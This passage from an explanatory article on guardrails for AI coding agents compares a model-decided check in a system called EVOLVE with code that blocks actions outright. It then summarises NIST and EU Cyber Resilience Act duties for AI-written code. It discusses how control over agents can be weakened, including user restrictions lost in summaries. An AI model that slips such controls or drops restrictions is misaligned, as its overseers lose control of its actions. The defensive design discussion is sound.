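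EVOLVE also leaves the final decision to a model, which considers the tool's result along with other evidence, so it is weaker than the deletion function described earlier, where the code's result is final. A stricter system would let the code block an action outright. It would also run the behaviour check described earlier on each revised guardrail, using a stored set of forbidden actions.

### Official guidance and the law

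NIST, the US standards agency, recommends several of these limits in its Secure Software Development Framework. It advises organizations to separate and protect their development environments, prevent unauthorized changes to code, and check the components they reuse. According to a July 2024 supplement on AI, the framework does not distinguish between human-written and AI-generated code, because developers should check all code before use. The guidance is voluntary unless a contract or another rule requires it.

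The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers that sell software or connected devices in the EU to protect their products against unauthorized access, keep a list of software components and deal with vulnerabilities. It has no exemption for code written by AI, so manufacturers remain responsible for code that a coding agent writes. As adopted in 2024, the law requires them to report actively exploited vulnerabilities from September 2026 and to meet most of their other duties from December 2027. It does not specifically require them to log rewritten prompts or preserve a user's restrictions in summaries.
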